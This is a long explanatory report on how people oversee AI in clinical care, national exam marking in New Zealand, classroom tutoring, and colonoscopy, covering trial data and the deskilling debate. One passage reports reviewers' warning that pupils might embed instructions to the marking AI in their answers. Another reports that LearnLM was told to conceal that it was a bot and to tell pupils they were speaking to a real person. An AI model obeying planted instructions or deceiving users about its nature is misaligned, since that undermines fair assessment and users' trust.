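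Another recent trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya to test an AI assistant for clinicians (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that family doctors do elsewhere. About half of the 103 officers had the assistant, which was built on GPT-4o. It read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red light with its advice.

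Expert reviewers found that the officers with the assistant more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers didn't have the assistant. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering a harmful error. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

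A panel of family doctors also examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant had shown a red light. They considered about 92% of its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their response to it was unjustified in 716. The officers seem to have rejected a lot of good advice. But no patients in the trial received care from the AI alone, so nobody knows whether following the advice more closely would have prevented treatment failures.

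Review also stopped some bad advice in Kenya. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes 1,469 patient records from 2024. Doctors found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of them. Clinicians kept 48 of these, or about 42%, out of their final notes and left in the other 67. In another 118 records, the AI's advice led clinicians to remove a risk they had introduced in their first notes. If the AI had worked alone, nobody would have stopped those 48 recommendations, although it might also have avoided many of the clinicians' mistakes.

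### The case for AI alone

In August 2026, JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla. The essay argues that having doctors review AI's work will soon make much of medical care worse. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow.

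Both Khoslas stand to gain financially if regulators let AI treat patients without a doctor. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic. Curai treats patients with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, whose models produced some of the results that the essay cites. The physician Vinay Prasad replies, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs; Docs upset*, that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That may be true, but then those essays need careful checking as well as this one.

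The argument starts from the premise that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. For example, Google's AMIE system held 159 text consultations with actors playing patients. Medical Economics reports that expert physicians approved of how it drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. A Microsoft system was correct roughly four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, and its tests cost less.

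These comparisons disadvantaged the doctors. Those in the Microsoft study couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and those compared with AMIE had to type to patients in an unfamiliar chat window. The AI's advantage was smaller in an experiment with 76 real emergency cases, listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, and the doctors did so in 55.3%. The premise is fairly well supported for reasoning from written information, but less so for getting that information from patients.

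Robert Wachter, a physician who wrote a book on AI in medicine, doubts that AI can get an accurate account of symptoms from patients. He cites an Oxford study in which lay people using a chatbot diagnosed cases much less accurately than the chatbot did when given a professional summary. In Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a bad headache, which the patient would not have done. The objection is fair, but real patients also play down symptoms and leave out what they think is irrelevant. Researchers should repeat the study with people who are ill.

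The next premise is that the gap will widen, because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it may lose their skills. AI is improving fast. The evidence that doctors lose skills, much of it from colonoscopy, is less settled, but the gap could widen even if they lost none.

The most contested premise is that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having doctors review its work makes it perform worse. Emanuel and his co-authors rely on the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. They also compare medicine with chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and, by 2017, computers alone were better than the best teams of people and computers.

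Their explanation is partly algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. About 75% of studies have found this aversion, and it is strongest among experts. Emanuel gives another reason in an interview, *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026): if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it will probably introduce more mistakes than they remove. The team-accuracy formula gives the same result, since such a system leaves doctors only one error to catch in 1,000 cases.

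However, o3's 60% is far below 99.9%. In 1,000 cases like those, it would get about 400 wrong, leaving many errors for a reviewer to correct. But doctors who were right on 15.9% of such cases might not be able to correct them.

The essay also treats old evidence unevenly. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss an analysis of 83 studies because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* describes what appears to be the same analysis, which found that AI was right 52.1% of the time and had no overall advantage over doctors. Discounting old models is reasonable when judging what AI can do now. But the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled were all published by June 2023, so few can have used a modern chatbot. They remain relevant only if how people treat advice changes more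 slowly than the models do. That seems likely, and the radiologists who were less accurate than GPT-4 alone in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues are consistent with it.

The best support from real patients is a study of 461 online urgent-care visits, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite in their reply to Wachter. An AI questioned each patient in a chat and recommended treatment, then a doctor who could see the recommendations treated the patient. Experts rated the AI's recommendations higher than the doctors'. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what seems to be the same study because it covered only simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and because the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. The doctors may also not have read the AI's advice.

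That 21% points to a gap in the essay's argument. An AI that is better than doctors on average can still be worse on some kinds of case, and it may be able to recognise some of those cases. The essay mentions studies in which doctors did at least as well as AI on an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder and on patients with atypical features. So even if doctors shouldn't review every output, it may still be worth having them review some. A clinic could let the AI treat the cases in which it has proved better and send the rest to a doctor.

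Emanuel and his co-authors conclude that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. They exclude physical procedures, as well as radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. An autonomous eye-screening system has already met the FDA's targets, so "some" is a cautious forecast. The bolder forecast of "many" depends on accuracy, regulation, liability and payment, and Emanuel says that none of those last three is in place.

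### Replies from doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA) insists that doctors must stay involved. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, AMA chief executive John Whyte asked whether people with chest pain "really want to go to the ER and be treated by an LLM". That many people would say no isn't evidence about which treatment is safer. Whyte's objections to the research are stronger. According to TecnoAndroid, he points out that many of the studies were simulations, some were not blinded, and not all of them support the essay's conclusion.

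The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) concedes more than Whyte's question suggests, since it does not aim to preserve every task that doctors now perform. It calls for doctors to help determine which tasks technology can safely support and where human oversight remains essential. It says doctors remain responsible for weighing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals, but it offers no measurements showing that they do this better than an AI would. The AMA also has an interest in this dispute, as the Khoslas do, because it represents doctors, whose income and authority depend on the answer.

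In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji objects to how the essay measures good care. He notes that health services have long distinguished processes, such as ordering the right test, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Hospitals have often improved their processes without helping patients. Most of the studies in the essay measured processes. In Kenya, notes and treatment plans improved, but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

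Ranji's argument is a good reason not to remove doctors on the basis of written cases. But the Kenyan trial tested clinicians using AI, so its disappointing result isn't evidence against AI working without them. If the officers rejected good advice, Emanuel could even cite the result in support of his view. We also need evidence that doctors' review helps patients and doesn't just produce better records.

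Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases. Both worked on the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 did so. But they argue that a diagnosis doesn't determine what to do next, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Patients often differ from those in the trials behind a guideline, or have different goals for treatment. A frail 85-year-old with cancer might prefer six good months at home to a year of chemotherapy. A doctor who departs from the guideline for such a patient has to answer for the decision, and Parsons and Rodman think an AI cannot do that, however accurate it is.

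Parsons and Rodman also write that a doctor's accountability is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result. Many existing reviews would not meet this condition. Someone who signs 200 AI-written treatment plans a day may take the blame for a mistake without having made a decision. The argument therefore supports giving doctors fewer decisions and more time for each, much more than it supports having them approve everything.

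Wachter also agrees with Emanuel that AI will often outperform doctors when it has the right facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in its way. But he compares doctors to the doormen of expensive apartment buildings, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints. Doctors similarly break bad news and help patients choose. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that a doctor who wrongly overrides the AI might kill a patient, whereas keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. Hospitals could avoid that danger by keeping doctors for these conversations without giving them a veto over every diagnosis.

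### What data could settle

A three-group trial could show whether a doctor's review makes AI care better or worse. An online clinic might randomly assign patients with suspected urinary infections to a doctor alone, to an AI whose decisions a doctor reviews, or to an AI alone with a doctor on call for emergencies. Researchers would count treatment failures, hospital admissions and deaths in each group. The results might differ for chest pain, so researchers would need separate trials for different kinds of problem.

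Such trials could need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, according to Agweyu and colleagues. The clinic might be using a different model by the time the results arrived. Emanuel also attributes the shortage of real-world studies to a lack of rules about approval, liability and payment, but regulators will want such studies before they write those rules. Smaller studies could at least show whether feedback reduces harmful overrides and whether patients give a chatbot all the relevant information. They could also test Parsons and Rodman's suggestion that doctors who must answer for a decision weigh the options differently.

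How much safety to give up for human accountability is a question of values that no trial can settle. Suppose AI alone led to 10 avoidable deaths per 100,000 patients, and AI with a doctor's review led to 12. Emanuel would presumably remove the review, while someone who thinks a person must answer for each treatment might accept the two extra deaths. Emanuel observes that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. Whether health services should respect that preference or try to change it is also a question of values.

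Patients could choose for themselves if they knew the error rates and could afford both kinds of care. Wachter predicted in his book that doctors with AI would provide the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". Patients who pay extra for a doctor's review will get worse care if AI alone is safer, and those who can't afford the review will bear the risk if it is less safe.

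## Can teachers keep control of marking and tutoring by machines?

A biopsy can show whether a doctor was right to override an AI system, but teachers rarely get such clear evidence. The right mark for an essay is roughly the one that experienced markers would agree on, so the only way to check a mark is to have the essay marked again. If a tutoring program leaves a pupil with a wrong idea about negative numbers, the mistake may not show until the class reaches algebra a year later, when nobody is likely to connect it to the program.

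AI systems now produce lesson material, feedback, marks and live tutoring, and teachers can control some of these more easily than others. A teacher can read a lesson plan, for example, before any pupil sees it. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) reports that six in ten American teachers use AI, most often for basic lesson plans and administrative work. These uses still have risks. Some teachers have built AI agents that write to parents in the teacher's own style, and Sparks reports a warning that this can make teachers less likely to remember important details about their pupils. Information Age's *Australian students using AI to complete assessments* reports a warning from the consultancy Learning First that teachers who rely too much on AI for their resources can harm their teaching.

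Feedback is harder to check than a mark. A comment such as "develop your second argument" could apply to thousands of essays, and a teacher has to read the essay to know whether it applies to this one. Somebody can mark a script again later, but a tutoring program replies within seconds, so the teacher must either approve each reply while the pupil waits or find out afterwards, if at all, what the pupil was told.

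### New Zealand's writing test

New Zealand already uses AI to mark a national test. Pupils need to meet literacy and numeracy standards to gain the country's main school qualification, and many first sit the tests in Year 10, at 14 or 15. According to the New Zealand Qualifications Authority's guide *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau*, simpler software has marked the reading test since 2021, and people still mark parts of the numeracy test and everything pupils write on paper. AI marks only the writing test, in which pupils write one piece of about 150 words and another of 250 to 300.

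The software learns from scripts that people have marked. It gives each piece of writing 0 to 4 points for each of accuracy (grammar, spelling and punctuation), content, language and structure, so a pupil can earn up to 32 points over two pieces. People then mark the scripts near the pass mark, and their result stands if it differs from the software's. The scores depend on what each pupil wrote, unlike England's calculated grades in 2020.

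NZQA used AI on more than 55,000 scripts in May 2025, and a year later it switched to its own model. Schools had said faster results would help them support pupils before the next attempt. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* credits the software and other changes with returning the 2025 results 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner than in 2024.

NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, told the broadcaster RNZ (2025) that in a trial with 36,000 pupils' work, the software had agreed with human markers 80% of the time, the same rate as if people had done the marking. The Otago Daily Times' *AI should assist teachers, not replace them* later reported that agreement was above 80%, that the number of check markers had fallen from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026, and that NZQA planned to extend automated marking in 2028.

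### What 80% agreement means

Two markers who handed out passes and fails at random would still agree on many scripts. An agreement rate of 80% can therefore describe good marking or rather poor marking, depending on how many pupils pass. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

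If two markers agree on 80% of scripts and each passes half, they would both pass 25% and both fail 25% by chance. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.60. If they still agree on 80% but each passes 80%, they would both pass 64% and both fail 4% by chance. Chance agreement rises to 68%, and kappa falls to (0.8 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375.

| Out of 100 scripts | Each marker passes 50 | Each marker passes 80 |
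|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 70 |
| Both fail | 40 | 10 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.375 |

In the last column, the software passes ten of the 20 pupils the human marker fails. NZQA reported about 80% agreement in the trial on whether pupils had achieved the standard, but calculating kappa also requires the pass rates.

Dong and Darr's independent review, *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (2026), compared the software's scores with human marks on 32,406 pieces of writing from the first test of 2026. The human markers had not seen the software's scores. The software and the markers gave the same score on a criterion 79.6% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.53. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, because most pieces get a 2 or a 3.

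For example, when scoring content on one question, the software agreed with the human markers on 83.5% of 8,686 pieces. But the markers had given 77% of the pieces a 3, so somebody who gave every piece a 3 without reading it would have agreed with them nearly as often. The software matched the markers on 94% of the pieces they had scored 3. It matched them on only about 40% of the pieces they had scored 2 or 4, and it moved scores towards the middle by giving most of the rest a 3.

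Kappa also has weaknesses, because it can be low even for good markers when nearly every script deserves the same score, and it counts a one-point difference as complete disagreement. A weighted version, widely used in research on essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It came to 0.76 for the separate criteria and 0.87 for a piece's total out of 16, and the software was within a point of the human total on 84.5% of pieces. Dong and Darr's sample also concentrated on scripts that were hard to mark or near the pass mark, so agreement across all scripts may be higher. Dong and Darr judged the software fit for continued use, which seems reasonable for a pass-or-fail test in which people mark the borderline cases.

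### Severity, blurring and bias

Software that marks too severely affects every script, not just the few hundred that a severe human marker would affect. But a consistent error is easier to correct once somebody has measured it. On average, the New Zealand software gave each piece 0.29 points fewer than the human markers did, or about 0.6 of a point out of 32 for the whole test. This difference could decide the result only for pupils close to the pass mark, and people mark those pupils' scripts anyway.

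The software also distinguished less between the criteria than human markers did. The correlations between its scores for content, language and structure were 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 would mean that the scores ranked the pieces identically. For human markers, they were 0.61 to 0.63. A pupil with good ideas in a muddled order would therefore tend to get similar scores from the software for content and structure. Pupils who fail receive a report on how they did against each part of the standard, which is meant to guide what schools teach them next. If those reports draw on the software's scores, a teacher could work on the wrong weakness even when the software correctly identified who failed.

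Dong and Darr found no substantial bias against any group. The software agreed with human markers on 80.7% of scores for Māori pupils and 79.1% for other pupils, and it agreed equally often for Pacific and non-Pacific pupils. In every comparison, however, it slightly widened the gap between pupils from schools with fewer social and economic barriers and pupils from schools with more, by 0.02 to 0.06 of a point. A comparison with human marks also cannot reveal a bias that the software has learned from the human markers, because the comparison treats their marks as correct.

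### Should markers see the software's score?

Klinkum told School News (2025) that AI marking, with people checking 40% of scripts, gives agreement "far higher than human-to-human". This is plausible, because most pupils far from the pass mark are easy to place. Suppose the software and a human marker would disagree about the result for 200 pupils in 1,000, and people check 400 scripts, including 150 of those 200. The check markers settle those 150 cases, which leaves 50 disagreements and raises agreement from 80% to 95%. This uses markers' time where a mistake would matter most, instead of having them approve every script.

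But the share of scripts that people mark seems to be falling. NZQA planned for 40% in 2025 and reported over a third in May that year. Dong and Darr give a figure of about 30%, or some 16,500 scripts: 10,000 near the pass mark, 5,500 that the software had flagged as doubtful or as raising a safety concern, and up to 1,000 with very low or very high scores. If the 34 check markers shared these equally, each would mark nearly 500.

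Some of that work is unnecessary, since about a quarter of the flagged scripts in an earlier round were blank. The flags may also miss scripts that people should see. A first review by the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER, 2026) found six outliers, and NZQA then added automatic checks to send odd answers to human markers. Dong and Darr were unsure whether these checks would catch a pupil who just copied out the question or the marking criteria. They also warned that pupils might write instructions to the AI into their answers to avoid being flagged.

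Dong and Darr suggest that NZQA could check fewer scripts near the pass mark, or have people review the software's scores there instead of marking blind. A review would probably be quicker, but markers would be approving a score instead of giving an independent second opinion. Dong and Darr cite high agreement in support, but it comes from markers who could not see the software's scores. In 1979 Roger Murphy found that examiners who re-marked scripts stayed closer to the original marks when they could see those marks. If markers see the software's scores, agreement may rise even if the marking gets worse. NZQA would then retrain the software on human marks that the software had influenced.

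They also suggest that NZQA have people mark 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen scripts, perhaps twice each. This would strengthen oversight by showing how well the software marks scripts that no person now reads, and how often two people agree. NZQA says it is considering how to act on the recommendations.

### Longer and less predictable work

An essay about a novel is harder to mark than a short piece with a pass-or-fail result. Brookes's *Marking the Markers* compared GPT-5 with three human markers on ten essays from a creative-writing course. After seeing a few marked examples, GPT-5 was 5.6 times as consistent as the human markers, and its feedback scored 61% higher for how easily students could act on it. But ten essays is a very small sample, and a consistent marker can still be inaccurate, for example by giving every essay 62 out of 100.

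A model that has not been shown marked examples may mark more harshly than people do. In 2024 Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, an American testing organisation, had GPT-4o score more than 13,000 school essays on a six-point scale. Its scores were about 0.9 points lower than those of human markers on average, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American pupils. GPT-4o is now an old model, and marked examples might have made it less harsh. But a teacher who saw only the suggested marks for one class of 30 would have had little chance of noticing the extra 0.2-point gap for Asian American pupils.

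NZQA can't assume that its software will do as well in other subjects. According to Dong and Darr, each new standard would need its own training data, a redesigned model and separate tests of accuracy and fairness. In history, for example, how fluently a student writes is not a reliable guide to whether the facts are right or the argument is original.

In England, AI alone is not allowed to determine a pupil's mark (Ofqual, 2026). The company No More Marking combines the judgements of teachers and AI there, using comparative judgement, in which a judge picks the better of two pieces of writing. Teachers make about 10% of the judgements, according to Eedi's *AI in Education #1*. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that the company has assessed nearly half a million pieces this way and checked the results by several methods. This evidence is the company's own, but the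 design has an advantage over having AI suggest marks if the teachers judge the writing for themselves. Researchers have tested teachers with deliberately wrong suggestions much less than they have tested doctors, so it is hard to say how many wrong marks a teacher would change.

### What teachers learn by marking

New Zealand's secondary teachers' union wants AI to assist teachers, not replace them, and favours a hybrid of human and machine marking, although its members are divided. One of its main arguments is that teachers learn professionally from marking. A teacher who marks scripts from other schools sees how pupils elsewhere handle the same task and where other markers draw the line between a pass and a fail. The teacher can then bring a better understanding of the standard to the classroom and share it with colleagues.

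Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking makes a similar argument, as reported by Eedi. She compares teachers with junior lawyers, who become senior lawyers by doing the dull work. She also argues that pupils are less likely to try to trick the software if they know a person is involved.

Neither the union nor Christodoulou gives a measurement of how much teachers learn from marking or whether their pupils benefit. The direct loss of learning from automating New Zealand's writing test is also limited, because even 100 markers were a small fraction of the country's secondary teachers. The loss would grow if NZQA automated marking in subjects with many more markers, and would grow much more if schools gave machines the everyday classroom marking through which nearly all teachers find out what their pupils have misunderstood. Teachers may also learn partly by discussing disagreements. If so, teachers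 in a department who all mark the same 20 scripts and argue about them could learn more than a teacher who marks 500 alone.

### Approving every message

Teachers may also learn from supervising an AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model adapted for teaching. For seven weeks, 91 pupils received a pre-written hint when they got the first question of a short unit wrong, and the other 74 received one-to-one help in a text chat. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them.

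A tutor had to approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's drafts before the pupil saw it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, had instructions to revise a draft until they would be happy to send it as their own.

| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
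| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM was about as good as the human tutors and may have been better at preparing pupils for the next topic, by 5.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. But no pupil worked with LearnLM unsupervised, so we can't tell from the trial what effect the tutors' changes had.

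The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. That rate alone could reflect either good drafts or careless tutors, but the edits suggest that the tutors were reading the drafts. In 44% of the edits, or about one draft in nine, the tutor adjusted the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain an answer they had already got right. Another 20% of the edits adjusted the tone, for example by greeting a pupil whom the tutor had helped before, and many of the smallest edits removed an emoji.

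We know much less about how well the tutors caught factual errors. The researchers report only five in the whole trial, including a wrong number in a question about common factors and a stray Chinese word. But they looked for errors only among the drafts that tutors had changed, so the count leaves out any wrong messages that tutors approved, and we don't know how many of those there were.

Even if the tutors caught every error, they would have found it hard to stay attentive when approving drafts. Each tutor saw an average of 213 drafts, so most would have finished the trial without meeting a factual error. The frequent problems with pace and tone gave them a reason to keep reading, but someone who reads for tone may not check the arithmetic. Approval was a form of oversight for pace and tone. To find out whether tutors also checked the mathematics or just approved it routinely, researchers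 would have to deliberately insert errors, as they have done with doctors, and count how many the tutors let through.

Tutors' approval could also become more routine outside a trial. Fourteen of the 17 tutors chose being able to support several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. A company that pays for tutors will want to use that capacity, and each additional chat leaves less time per message. LearnLM was instructed not to let pupils know it was a bot, and its instructions included a reply reminding rude pupils that they were "speaking to a real person". Pupils had heard beforehand that tutors might use AI, and the reply was roughly true as long as a tutor considered each message, but it would be much less true if the tutor were clicking through ten chats at once.

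Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM. One used to try to identify a pupil's misconception directly, but noticed that LearnLM asked pupils why they had chosen their answer. What the tutors learned may have improved the human tutoring during the trial, making LearnLM's advantage look smaller than it was.

### Leading the lesson instead

Teachers in a larger trial in Sierra Leone did not approve messages. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. The others had their usual lessons.

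The teachers controlled the lesson around the AI. They set the lesson's goals and wrote the opening prompts that pupils typed in. Pupils then worked with Gemini in pairs while the teacher walked round the room helping those who were stuck, and the lesson ended with a teacher-led class discussion of what they had learned. Teachers could not have approved every message. Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, about 300 an hour in each class. If half were Gemini's, a teacher would have had to approve one about every 23 seconds, with no time for anything else.

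Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google had an interest in the result, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, set the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The trial compared ordinary teaching with a package of tablets or computers, work in pairs, planned lessons and AI, so it can't show how much the teachers' leadership contributed. It also doesn't report how often Gemini made mistakes in the mathematics.

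The two trials gave teachers different kinds of control. Eedi's tutors could stop a bad message but had to check every message. The Sierra Leonean teachers could stop very few bad messages, but they chose the task, saw who was struggling and could correct a misunderstanding in front of the whole class. This was also demanding. One teacher described pupils with weak reading calling for help "from all angles" and said the class was harder to manage than usual.

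Gains also varied widely. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more than weaker ones. In Grade 8, the Gemini classes did about 0.35 standard deviations better than the classes without it, but in Grade 7 they did 0.08 worse. Only 16 of the classes were in Grade 7, so a few unusual classes could have produced that result. If the effect is real, a Grade 7 teacher would have had trouble noticing it, because pupils across the trial were keen to use Gemini and about 97% of the messages were on topic. The sign that younger pupils might be learning less came only from comparing their scores on a common test with those of similar classes without Gemini.

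## Do professionals lose skill when machines do the work?

A teacher who doesn't understand negative numbers won't notice when an AI tutor explains them wrongly. But reviewers don't always need to be able to do the whole task themselves. An editor can spot a weak chapter in a novel they could never have written. Similarly, some colonoscopy software draws a box around each suspected growth on the live video, and a doctor can dismiss a box around a harmless fold without being good at searching the bowel. However, a doctor who had lost the skill of searching could correct only the software's false alarms, not find the growths it missed, and missed growths are the more dangerous mistake in a test for early cancer.

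Doctors might search badly without software for several reasons. They may have lost a skill they once had (deskilling), or never acquired it because a system did the practice tasks for them during training (never-skilling). They may also still have the skill but pay less attention while they use the software regularly. Greengrass adds mis-skilling, in which people learn a system's mistakes as if they were correct.

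Researchers would have to take the software away for several months to tell deskilling from a lapse of attention. A lapse should end soon after the doctors realise that they are searching alone, while a lost skill should return only with practice. Detecting never-skilling requires a comparison group that trains without AI, because trainees usually improve with or without it. A trainee whose test score rises from 50 to 60 with AI might have reached 70 without it. Both groups also have to take the test without AI, preferably some weeks after the training. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's accuracy just after using AI declined from week to week. The experiment had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so the decline may have had another cause, such as boredom.

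### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish centres that introduced colonoscopy software at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before and after it was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

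Before the doctors had the software, they found at least one precancerous growth (adenoma) or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they got it, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working with it switched off. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing growths in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than a few months earlier.

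But in a before-and-after study, anything else that changed between autumn and winter could also explain the drop. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres gave the free slots to patients on their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with the software, but the doctors were not necessarily busier overall, since they had stopped screening.

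Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. They also had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when most of the searching happens. Zhou (2025) stresses this gap in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, because withdrawal time can strongly affect how many adenomas a doctor finds.

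The centre that started with the highest detection rate had the largest drop, about 12 percentage points. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, because a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good three months, with or without new software.

The doctors' results with the software are also puzzling. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which was better than their unaided rate that winter but below their 28.4% rate before the software arrived. If they had only come to depend on the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they did before it arrived. The software may have made up for only about half of what they had lost, the winter's patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference from the earlier rate may be chance.

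The software appears to help when compared with unaided colonoscopies from the same winter, but not when compared with those from the previous autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials of such software may have exaggerated its benefit, because doctors in the control groups had also been using it and may have been performing below their usual standard. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the control-group doctors in each trial had used AI.

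*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks because the doctors found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, so the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half. Also, a less attentive doctor would presumably overlook small growths first.

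### Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) was more reassuring. It followed doctors at a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had detection software, and the centre divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They plotted a running total of detection successes and failures, in which a lasting change in a doctor's performance appears as a bend in the line.

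Detection without the software did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived got better at finding them without it, and the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes this as robust evidence, but notes that the study took place at one centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the software on the research team.

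The matching has another problem. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without the software as with it. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. But doctors seldom overlook an invasive cancer, so sicker patients may also have ended up in the rooms without software. If so, there was more to find in those rooms, and the steady detection rate there is less reassuring than it seems.

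In a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after the software was removed as before they used it.

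| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Three months before the software arrived and three months after | Three years with software in half the rooms | Before, during and after use of the software |
| Colonoscopies in the main analysis | 1,443 | 4,712 | 5,013 |
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | Doctors at one centre, no beginners | Six experienced, seven less experienced |
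| Unaided work compared with | The same doctors' earlier work | The same doctors' earlier work | The same doctors' earlier work |
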